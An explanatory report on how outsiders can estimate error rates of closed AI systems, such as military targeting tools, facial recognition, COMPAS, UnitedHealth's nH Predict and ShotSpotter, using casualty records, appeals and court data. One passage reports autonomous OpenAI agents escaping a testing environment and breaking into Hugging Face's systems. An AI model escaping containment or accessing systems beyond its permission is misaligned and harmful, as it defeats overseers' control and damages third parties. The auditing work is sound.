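# Estimating error rates of closed AI systems from outside outcome data

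## What an outside analyst can see of a closed AI system

Governments and companies use AI to pick bombing targets, match faces in a crowd, screen insurance claims, drive cars and talk to people in distress. Many of these systems are closed, meaning nobody outside the organisation that runs one can inspect its model, its inputs, its logs or the records of its use. To estimate how often such a system errs, an outsider has to work from outcome data, which are records of what happened after someone used it, such as deaths, crashes, appeals or complaints. Most of the methods come from older fields with a similar problem, such as counting war dead and checking compliance with arms treaties.

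Closure comes in degrees. Anyone can type questions into a public chatbot and study the answers, which auditors call black-box access, but an outsider cannot read the conversations other people have had with it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, and an army's targeting tool does not offer even that. (Fuller access, to a model's internals and the paperwork around it, would allow substantially more scrutiny, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues.)

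### Why outsiders cannot look inside

Military secrecy is the plainest reason an outside analyst may see little of a closed AI system. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for spotting people and vehicles in drone footage with computer vision, reached the wars in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military still keeps secret how many of its strikes there Maven assisted. Militaries can also withhold outcome data. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command publishes a count of its airstrikes in Somalia, at least 104 in 2026 by the start of December, but stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

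Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli army was using in Gaza, but could not document when or where the army used them, or how much officers combined them with other intelligence. It relied on officials' public statements, press reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and data that the army had apparently published by mistake in the source code of a website about evacuations.

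Companies give other reasons for limiting access, chiefly trade secrets and privacy. Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact anything not already public (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

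Sometimes the records do not exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists poor documentation and the lack of effective logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI, and notes that developers often see documentation as optional work that slows them down.

The law usually does not require anyone to report AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but the authorities that receive these reports do not have to publish them. California's SB 53 covers only a few leading developers and a narrow class of grave events. According to Goyal and colleagues, it did not cover the Hugging Face breach. New York has a similarly narrow law that takes effect in 2027. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found no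 other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026, so most of the world's AI deployments are under no such duty.

Several kinds of outsiders study closed AI systems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by the access they typically have. Regulators may get to see documentation or logs, while academics, civil society groups and ordinary users have black-box access at best. Casualty recorders, who list the dead of a war strike by strike, do not need access to the weapon, and their lists can influence governments. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) describes how the US Department of Defense acknowledged those deaths in Yemen after Airwars, a casualty-recording group, had documented the campaign. Journalists find insiders who will talk, and they also work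 with casualty recorders. The Intercept and Airwars jointly published the Maven investigation, which appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Litigants, such as the families now suing chatbot companies over suicides, can force the release of documents through their lawsuits.

Whoever records incidents also decides which ones to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on three public repositories and found that every record had come through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and that none contained a child's own account. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report.

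### From decisions to recorded harms

Several steps lie between the use of a system and an entry in somebody's list. Suppose an organisation makes $D$ decisions: strikes, police stops, claim denials. The AI takes part in a share $a$ of them. Some share $e$ of its outputs are wrong. A wrong output does harm with chance $h$, which is below 1 because a human may catch the mistake or the mistake may not matter. And a harm that happened makes its way into a given list with chance $r$, the recording probability. Multiplying along the chain gives the number of recorded harms:

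$$R = D \times a \times e \times h \times r$$

Take 10,000 decisions, with the AI involved in half. If 2% of its outputs are wrong, that makes 100 wrong outputs. If half of those do harm, there are 50 harms, and with a recording probability of 0.4 an outsider finds 20 of them:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 20$$

If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4% and the recording probability halves from 0.4 to 0.2, there are 200 wrong outputs and 100 harms, and the outsider again finds 20 of the harms. The system is twice as dangerous, but an outsider who has only the count cannot tell the two cases apart.

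The halving is plausible. A military command can cause it overnight by no longer publishing casualty assessments. It can also happen gradually. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that public attention to AI increases reports while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy, and suggests that the resulting under-reporting probably far outweighs the extra attention. Analysts therefore can't avoid the problem by looking at trends, because the recording probability, however low, cancels out of a year-to-year comparison only if it stays constant.

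Other writers divide the chain differently. Mengesha and colleagues split a raw incident count into the propensity to report, the exposure and the harm rate. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven, decisions, conversations or strikes, and the harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. Exposure is unusually easy to find for driverless cars, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes it from California's official records of autonomous miles. In the worked example, the harm rate is 50 in 10,000 decisions, or 0.5%. Dividing instead by the 5,000 decisions in which the AI took part gives 1%, so an analyst has to justify the choice of denominator.

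A harm rate combines how often the system is wrong with how often its errors hurt someone, so it is not an error rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the two and notes that this requires either test data with known error rates or a log of near misses, which are failures that somebody caught in time. Aviation has a mature system for collecting near misses, but an outsider studying a closed AI system will generally have neither such a log nor the test data.

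If each of the 20 recorded harms followed from a different wrong output, then at least 20 of the 5,000 AI outputs, or 0.4%, were wrong. The data give no useful upper bound, because every output could have been wrong if very few errors did harm or very few harms reached the list. Statisticians call a quantity identified when the data and the stated assumptions determine a single value for it. Here the data only place the error rate between 0.4% and 100%, and most of the work in this field consists of finding extra evidence or defensible assumptions that narrow this range. Even the lower bound depends on counting harmful decisions rather than deaths. Two strikes caused the more than 140 deaths in Yemen, so an analyst who entered deaths in the equation would overstate the count by a factor of about 70.

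The lower bound also rests on the assumption that every recorded harm came from an AI error, which may be false. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle. The harm came from what people concluded about the men inside it and from the order that followed. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by Katrina Manson, so until then anyone listing these deaths had no reason to connect them with AI.

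Harms of this sort can outnumber the ones an analyst is looking for. In the worked example, 4,900 of the AI's outputs were right. If just 1% of those lead to harm anyway, through a bad order or bad luck, there are 49 further harms, of which about 20 reach the list, doubling the count without any additional AI errors. The 5,000 decisions made without AI add their own harms. Some entries do not describe harm to a particular person. Of twelve records that Mengesha and colleagues matched to a question about chatbots and self-harm in 2025, three were reports of safety tests, three were composite narratives, and six were individual cases. The missing step is attribution, which means showing that the AI system, rather than an order, an operator or circumstances, caused a harm.

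### Two error rates for one system

People use "error rate" to mean shares of very different groups, and two versions matter most for systems that flag people. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of people who should not have been flagged that the system flagged anyway. Both rates have the same numerator, the number of people wrongly flagged, but one denominator may be a hundred or a thousand times larger than the other.

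A system's false discovery rate can be much higher than its false positive rate, as with Lavender, an Israeli military system. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), which draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the system scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents on their likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or to Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. Before the army approved its wide use, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and judged that 90% were marked correctly. That is a false discovery rate of 10%, or 3,700 people if it held for the whole list. Those 3,700 people would be 0.16% of the roughly 2.27 million residents who were not militants, which is the false positive rate.

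Police facial recognition is a second case. In 2024–25, live facial recognition cameras used by London's Metropolitan Police produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology. The force prefers to quote a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which divides the false alerts by the more than three million faces scanned, as the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported. The British Transport Police's cameras at London railway stations had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and produced one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch.

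| System | People assessed | Flagged | Flagged wrongly | False discovery rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | 2.3 million | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% | 0.16% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.0003% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.0003% |

The two police forces have the same false positive rate, to the precision anyone publishes, and false discovery rates at opposite ends of the scale. The difference lies in how many true matches the cameras made. Where a system finds hardly anyone it is looking for, even a very rare mistake can make up most of its alerts. (One alert is of course a tiny sample, and the trial has gone on since: Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reported its extension to November.)

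The percentages in the Lavender row are less certain than they look. They apply the result of one early sample to a list whose length kept changing, because officers moved the score above which a person counted as a target. They also rely on the army's own view of who belonged to Hamas. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data had included civil defence workers, and an analyst who classed such people as civilians could arrive at a higher error rate. The army denied using AI to incriminate targets and described its systems as auxiliary tools. Outsiders don't know how many militants Lavender missed, but that number hardly affects the false positive rate, which would still round to 0.16% if Lavender had missed 10,000.

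An error rate has to be multiplied by the size of the group it describes. The rate is 10% of the 37,000 marked people, or 0.16% of all 2.3 million scored residents, and both give about 3,700 errors. Someone who took the 0.16% figure from a press release and applied it to the 37,000 marked people would get about 60.

### Which method addresses which link

Four approaches from other fields can help with the unknown terms. Capture-recapture, also called multiple systems estimation, uses the overlap between several incomplete lists to estimate how many cases all of them missed, which helps estimate the recording probability. Open-source investigation reconstructs single events from public traces such as photographs, videos and satellite images, and can help establish attribution and whether a wrong output caused the harm. Incident databases collect press and user reports and supply the count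 of recorded harms, the left-hand side of the equation. Arms-control verification, in which states declare what they hold and inspectors check the declarations, suggests a way to learn the number of decisions and the AI's share in them, which usually only the operator knows. The remaining term, the share of outputs that are wrong, is easiest to estimate where a body such as a court or appeals board later rules publicly on individual decisions.

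## Error rates from decisions whose outcomes become public

Some AI systems inform decisions about named people, and a public body later records what happened to them. Court files, for example, show whether police rearrested a released defendant, and appeals records show whether a reviewer upheld an insurer's denial. An outsider who can match decisions to these records can estimate an error rate without access to the model, provided the records cover enough of the decisions.

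The analyst obtains a list of decisions, links each to a later outcome, defines what counts as a wrong decision, and tabulates the results. For a system that flags people, the table has four cells, because the system either flagged a person or did not, and a flag would have been either right or wrong. The analyst uses the table to calculate the false discovery rate, the false positive rate, and the false negative rate, which is the share of true cases that the system missed.

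Obtaining the decisions is often the hardest part. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes several ways to get them. Researchers used court orders to get records from the US immigration authorities' risk-scoring tool. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the Dutch tax administration's system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. It had only ready-made error tables for men and women, but these still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. The best-known study of this kind began with a public records request.

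### COMPAS and the choice of error rate

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, did not publish the formula. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the newsroom ProPublica tested COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, where judges could see them when deciding whom to release before trial.

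The sheriff's office gave ProPublica scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. Its reporters checked 400 of the matches by hand and found that 3.75% were wrong. ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, not counting minor offences such as traffic tickets. It counted a score of 5 or more as a flag. The table covers the 7,214 people whose follow-up was long enough, most of whom were Black or white.

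| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica emphasized the false positive and false negative rates. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that judges need to know how often high scores turn out to be correct, and that by this measure the tool performed about equally for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp similarly found in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that a given score meant roughly the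 same chance of rearrest for either group.

Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result at about the same time. If $p$ is the share of a group that goes on to reoffend, the three error rates obey

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

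where FPR, FDR and FNR are the false positive, false discovery and false negative rates. In ProPublica's table, police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones. Suppose a tool had the same false discovery rate (39%) and the same false negative rate (37%) for both groups. Its false positive rate would then be about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. No imperfect tool can equalise all three rates while $p$ differs, so somebody has to decide which rate matters most, and more data cannot make that decision.

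In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Barenstein also reported a mistake in the data. ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off correctly to people who did not reoffend but had kept too many of those who did, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The false positive and false negative rates remain usable because each is calculated within a single outcome group. The false discovery rate is distorted because it mixes the two groups. If the surplus reoffenders had the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders, removing them raises the false discovery rate for all defendants from 39% to about 48%. An error in the linking step can therefore distort the figures one side relies on without affecting the other side's.

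Auditors' poor access to data, which Zaccour and colleagues name as the main cause of disputes like this one, explains only part of it. Better access would have helped with the cut-off, and with a suspicion they mention that ProPublica's data lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses. But the main disagreement was about which rate to compare, and Northpointe was a party to it despite having full access.

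It was also never settled whether rearrest was the right outcome to check the predictions against. Many crimes go unsolved, and police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. If they arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, then some of the "correct" flags in the table's first row reflect policing as much as behaviour, and the error table can't separate the two.

### When only some outcomes are visible

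A defendant in jail cannot commit the offence that the score predicted. ProPublica's table includes only people who reoffended within two years or spent at least two years outside custody, so it omits people whom judges kept in jail for long, some of whom may be there because of their score. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives this problem its name. The decision under study determines whose outcomes are visible, and those people may differ from the rest in ways that the data do not record. For example, a judge may have jailed a defendant after noticing something in court that never reached the file.

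Suppose a tool flags 1,000 defendants. Judges jail 400 of them and release 600, and 240 of those released stay out of trouble. Among released people, the false discovery rate is 40%. Among all 1,000, it could be as low as 24%, if every jailed defendant would have reoffended, or as high as 64%, if none would have. In general, if $s$ is the share of decisions with a visible outcome and $v$ is the share of those that were wrong, then

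$$s\,v \;\le\; \text{error rate} \;\le\; s\,v + (1-s)$$

The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind around 1990. They require no assumptions about the unseen cases, and the distance between them is always $1-s$, where $s$ is the visible share of cases. Collecting ten times as many decisions does not narrow them if $s$ stays the same.

Differences between judges can narrow the bounds on a tool's error rate. Many courts assign bail cases roughly by rota, so one judge's defendants resemble another's. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of flagged defendants, and 38% of those released stay out of trouble. Then between 34% and 44% of all flagged defendants in that caseload would stay out of trouble if released. If the rota makes the caseloads alike, the same bounds hold for everyone the tool flagged, give or take sampling error. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*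 (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used New York City judges' differing release rates to extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. This gives a single estimate instead of a range, but the estimate depends on how the trend across judges is extended beyond the most lenient real one. The outsider also needs to know which judge decided each case, and can rarely get the equivalent information about a private company's reviewers.

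### UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the appeals record

Insurance denials have the same problem in a severe form, because only an appeal reveals whether a denial was wrong, and few people appeal.

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Families of patients in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private, publicly funded alternatives to the US government's own health insurance for older people, sued in November 2023. They allege that the company let the tool override doctors. In both the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) and the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) they put its error rate at 90% and the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%.

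Taking both figures at face value, out of 100,000 denials patients appeal 200. They win 180 and lose 20. Nobody tests the other 99,800. If all the untested denials were right, the error rate is 180 in 100,000, or 0.18%. If all of them were wrong, it is 99.98%. (Since a denial is a kind of flag, this is a false discovery rate. Nobody appeals an approval, so appeals reveal nothing about care that the insurer should have refused.)

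The top of this range falls if we assume that unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones. Then at most 90% of the 99,800 unappealed denials, or 89,820, were wrong. Adding the 180 reversals gives 90,000, which lowers the highest possible error rate from 99.98% to 90%. The "90% error rate" is therefore an upper bound under a favourable assumption. Using it as an estimate requires the stronger assumption that unappealed denials are wrong exactly as often as appealed ones. The phrase was still circulating almost three years after the suit began, when Potter (2026) wrote *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* to correct posts that presented it as breaking news.

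#### Where the two figures come from

The plaintiffs plead the 90% figure "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they expect to prove later. They allege that over 90% of denials are reversed through appeals, but if patients appeal only 0.2% of denials, they must mean 90% of the appealed ones. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and adds that the figure appears to relate to all insurers' Medicare Advantage plans.

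The plaintiffs take the 0.2% from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* (Pollitz, Lo and colleagues, 2023), a study by the health-policy organisation KFF. It covers plans that individuals buy on the government website HealthCare.gov, which are a different kind of insurance from the plans in the lawsuit. Customers of the HealthCare.gov plans appealed 90,599 of 48.3 million denials, or 0.19%. Insurers upheld 59% of the appealed denials, so the reversal rate that goes with the 0.2% is 41%, less than half of what the lawsuit alleges. Most of the denials also had nothing to do with medical judgement, since plans cited medical necessity for only about 2% of them.

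Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment across all kinds of care. Insurers denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), is even closer to the nH Predict case, as it covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities. According to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), 19 insurers with about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members denied 12% of requests for these admissions in June 2024. Patients and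 providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate | Highest if unappealed denials are no more often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% | 90% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2021 | 0.19% | 41% | 0.08% | 99.9% | 41% |
| Medicare Advantage, all care, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% | 80.7% |
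| Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% | 95% |

The plaintiffs' 90% reversal rate looks plausible for appealed nursing-facility denials. According to Puresource News, the inspector general found a 97% reversal rate for such denials by naviHealth. The plaintiffs' 0.2% appeal rate is about ninety times too low for denied admissions. Correcting it strengthens part of their case, because it raises the lowest possible error rate from 0.18% to 17%.

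However, the inspector general counted refusals to admit patients, while the lead plaintiff's complaint in the lawsuit is that an insurer ended a stay. Gene Lokken, who was 91, had broken a leg and an ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care after about 19 days, and his appeal failed. Appeals over the end of a stay go to an outside reviewer, so their reversal rate may differ from the rate for refused admissions.

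#### Are unappealed denials less often wrong?

Appealed denials may be more likely to be wrong than other denials, because a doctor with a strong case has more reason to appeal. But appealing also takes stamina and knowledge. The plaintiffs argue that the insurer counts on patients being too ill or too poorly informed to object. If they are right, the patients with the greatest need may be the least likely to appeal.

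A random sample of denials can test the assumption because it includes people who never appealed. In an earlier report, the inspector general had expert reviewers examine a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials issued by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in the first week of June 2019 (HHS OIG, 2022). The report found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. In 2019, according to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals.

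Suppose the 13% holds for all denials that year. Even if none of the appealed denials were errors by the reviewers' standard, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong could not exceed 13 divided by 92.5, or about 14%. If all the appealed denials were errors, it would be about 6%. Both figures are so far below 80% that the margin of error for a sample of 250, around four percentage points either way, makes no difference. The assumption holds easily for Medicare Advantage as a whole in 2019, but the ceiling it gives is far too high.

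Later appeals data are harder to reconcile with such a low number. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%. If people had already been appealing most of the wrong denials, the additional appeals should have failed more often and lowered the success rate, but it stayed above 80%. For nursing-facility admissions, the lower bound of 17% exceeds the 13% from the 2019 sample. Either such denials are wrong more often than others, or practice has changed, or many reversals don't indicate errors. The AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the high reversal rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed".

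These findings cannot simply be applied to nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says it did not use the tool until 1 July 2019, about three weeks after the sampled denials. But the sample does show that expert review of randomly chosen denials would measure the error rate much more precisely than appeals do. Patients appealed about 470,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, and those appeals leave a range of 88 percentage points for the possible error rate. Expert review of 250 randomly chosen denials narrows that range to about eight points.

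#### Does a reversal mean an error?

Even the lower bounds depend on treating each reversal as a mistake. KFF notes that a doctor may have left documents out of the first request, in which case the denial was correct on the information the insurer had. If missing documents explain a third of the reversals, the lower bound for all Medicare Advantage care falls from 9.3% to 6.2%. KFF also counts partial reversals, such as an insurer granting some of the therapy sessions it had refused.

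HHS OIG found that insurers had rejected some requests for lack of documents even though the records already in the file were enough to justify the care, so missing paperwork is not always the true explanation. Appeals also sometimes uphold wrong denials. The arithmetic above counts the 20 failed appeals as correct denials, and it would count Lokken's failed appeal the same way. If some of those 20 denials were wrong, the upper bound without assumptions moves even closer to 100%.

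A wrong denial also does not necessarily mean that the tool's prediction was wrong. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all. If a reviewer ignored a sound prediction and denied the claim, a reversal would be wrongly counted as the tool's error. The industry-wide data do not record which denials involved AI. Attributing errors to the tool requires other kinds of evidence.

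#### What the lawsuit may reveal

The court has dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims proceed over whether UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. *Order* (2026), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, gave the plaintiffs much of the evidence they had requested. UnitedHealth must produce internal documents that analyse nH Predict, records of how its AI review board oversaw the tool, and policies going back to January 2017, before it adopted the tool. It does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

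A verdict is unlikely soon. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On 1 September the court postponed a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. If the internal documents include a count of predictions that proved wrong, the plaintiffs could replace the 90% figure with a measured rate, although much of what companies produce in lawsuits stays confidential.

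### ShotSpotter and disputed standards of truth

The parties disagree about what ShotSpotter's outcome data are evidence of, whereas in insurance they at least agree that an appeal decision is some evidence about the denial. ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire in cities. Software picks out likely gunshots, SoundThinking's human reviewers check them, and police go to the location. The system's error rate therefore reflects the combined performance of the software and the reviewers.

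SoundThinking advertises an accuracy of about 97%, based on audits it commissioned from the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics. The audits covered 2019 to 2021 and found a false alert rate of about 0.5%. They counted only the errors that police customers had reported to the company and treated all other alerts as correct. But an officer who searches a street and finds nothing usually can't tell whether the alert was false or the gunman left no trace, and has little reason to file a complaint either way.

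In a 2024 audit of the police department's ShotSpotter contract, the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, examined what share of alerts police had confirmed as shootings. In the eight months sampled, the share ranged from 8% to 20%. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771.

An unconfirmed alert may still have been real gunfire, because someone may have fired into the air, picked up the casings or used a revolver, which does not eject any. The 771 unconfirmed alerts have no visible outcome, like the unappealed denials. The false discovery rate for that month was between 5%, if all of them were real gunfire, and 87%, if none were. SoundThinking's method in effect uses the low end, and a headline saying that only 13% of alerts are accurate implies the high end.

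The New York data do allow a rough test of the vendor's figure. Suppose only 0.5% of the 940 alerts were false, which leaves about 935 real shootings. Police confirmed 122, so they would have found proof at just 13% of the places where someone had fired a gun. If they find proof at half of them, there were about 244 real shootings and the false discovery rate was 74%. The argument comes down to how good police are at confirming gunfire, a number that neither side's accuracy figure contains. An outsider could look for it in shootings known from another source, say hospital records of gunshot wounds, by checking how often officers also found casings. (Shootings that wound someone probably leave more evidence than the rest, so this would overstate how often a search succeeds.)

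The 47 unfounded alerts made up 5% of the month's alerts, ten times the false-alert share in SoundThinking's audits, even without counting any of the 771 as false. This may be because New York is unusually noisy, or because customers report only a small part of the errors they find.

### How poor data mislead an audit

Even when the standard is settled and every outcome is visible, an outsider may receive a small or damaged set of records. To measure how this affects an audit, Zaccour and colleagues built their own models so they could compare an auditor's conclusions from poor data with those from good data.

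The researchers used two public datasets and trained a model on each. One dataset covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and its model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and its model predicts who has public health insurance. The researchers used 70% of the records for training and kept 30% for the audit. The simulated auditor estimated gaps between racial groups, such as the difference in how often the model flagged Black and white parolees. The researchers repeated this over 100 random splits to get a 95% confidence interval for each gap, then degraded the data and counted how many of the new estimates still fell inside that interval.

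The auditor had one of three levels of access. At the lowest, the organisation supplied only error tables for each group. At the next, the auditor had individual records with true outcomes, and either had the model's predictions or could query the model for them. In the third, the auditor had individual records but no predictions, knew the model's type and configuration, and had to train a copy.

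Adding random noise to the error tables to protect privacy (differential privacy) rarely led the auditor to a wrong conclusion about which group the model disadvantaged, unless there was a lot of noise or the sample was small. Estimates of the size of the gap were less reliable. With 1,000 records and a moderate amount of noise, between 8% and 63% of the estimates fell inside the interval, depending on the dataset and the size of the true gap. That may be accurate enough for a first check for discrimination, but not for someone who needs to know the size of the gap.

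With individual records, cutting the sample by 70% reduced the share of estimates inside the interval from 100% to 68% on average. In one case where the true gap was seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500 showed a gap in the wrong direction. An auditor using one of those samples would have concluded that the model disadvantaged white parolees.

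Even small gaps in the records could make estimates unreliable. When 1% of the values of the most important inputs were missing for the disadvantaged group only, 72% of estimates stayed inside the interval for an auditor with access to the model, and 25% for one working with a copy. Losing entire inputs was also a problem. The insurance audit became unreliable after losing two or three of the least important inputs, and the parole audit after losing five to seven. An auditor who already has the model's stored predictions avoids this problem because they don't need to run the model again.

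Copying the model worked about as well as using its actual predictions when the audit samples were equally large, but training the copy uses up most of the records. In the parole case, the auditor would have needed about 20,000 records instead of 7,750 to get at least 90% of estimates inside the interval. Making the copy also requires knowing how the original model was built, which the operator of a closed system has little reason to disclose.

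Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones, did worst. Where the true gap was large, fewer than 1% of estimates fell inside the interval with each of the four generators. One generator, PrivBayes, made the groups look equal whether the true gap was large or small. An organisation that gives auditors synthetic records, citing privacy, may therefore be hiding the disparity they are looking for, perhaps unknowingly.

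These simulations make the auditor's task easier in one respect, because every record includes the true outcome and the person's race. The parole dataset also contains only people whom Georgia had already released, so it cannot show how the model would have performed on prisoners who were not released.

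## Open-source investigation of individual harms

Courts and appeals boards rarely rule on air strikes, so outsiders use open-source investigation to find out whether a strike killed civilians. An investigation can often show which side caused a particular harm, but it does not by itself show how often such harm occurs, and it rarely uncovers evidence about the software that helped choose the target.

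### From a claim to a graded incident

Airwars uses the incident as its unit. Its *Methodology note* (2023) for the war in Gaza defines an incident as a time and place at which, according to some source, an explosive weapon killed or injured civilians. Strikes that killed only fighters or hurt nobody are not incidents under this definition.

Airwars researchers who read the local language begin by searching news sites, reports by other monitoring groups, neighbourhood Facebook pages and video channels for an allegation with a date and a place. They then look for every other public source on the same event, save a copy of each and file the copies under one code. Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) calls an incident at this stage "researched", meaning that nobody has yet reviewed a death toll or assigned responsibility. A second team reads all the sources, writes an account of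 the event, sets a range for the number of dead and injured, and checks whether the sources blame the same side. Their work goes through at least three rounds of review before Airwars publishes it.

Geolocators look for the exact spot of a strike by matching buildings and roads in photographs or videos to satellite images. Under Airwars' *Methodology*, the team can record an "exact location" only if an image shows the damage. Without one, even if ten posts name the same school, the team records the school only as a "nearby landmark", since the bomb could have landed next door.

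To identify whose aircraft caused the harm, Airwars compares the date and location of each incident with the strikes that militaries have announced. These announcements can be vague. The US-led coalition against the Islamic State usually named only the largest town in a province, and Russia named only the governorate. Weapon fragments can help narrow down who was responsible. Airwars and a partner, Armament Research Services, run a public collection of photographed remnants that munitions experts have identified.

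The team then grades the evidence of civilian harm.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A military has accepted responsibility for killing or injuring the civilians |
| Fair | At least two credible sources report the harm, and a military was probably active nearby that day |
| Weak | Only one source makes the claim |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who did it, or about whether civilians came to harm |
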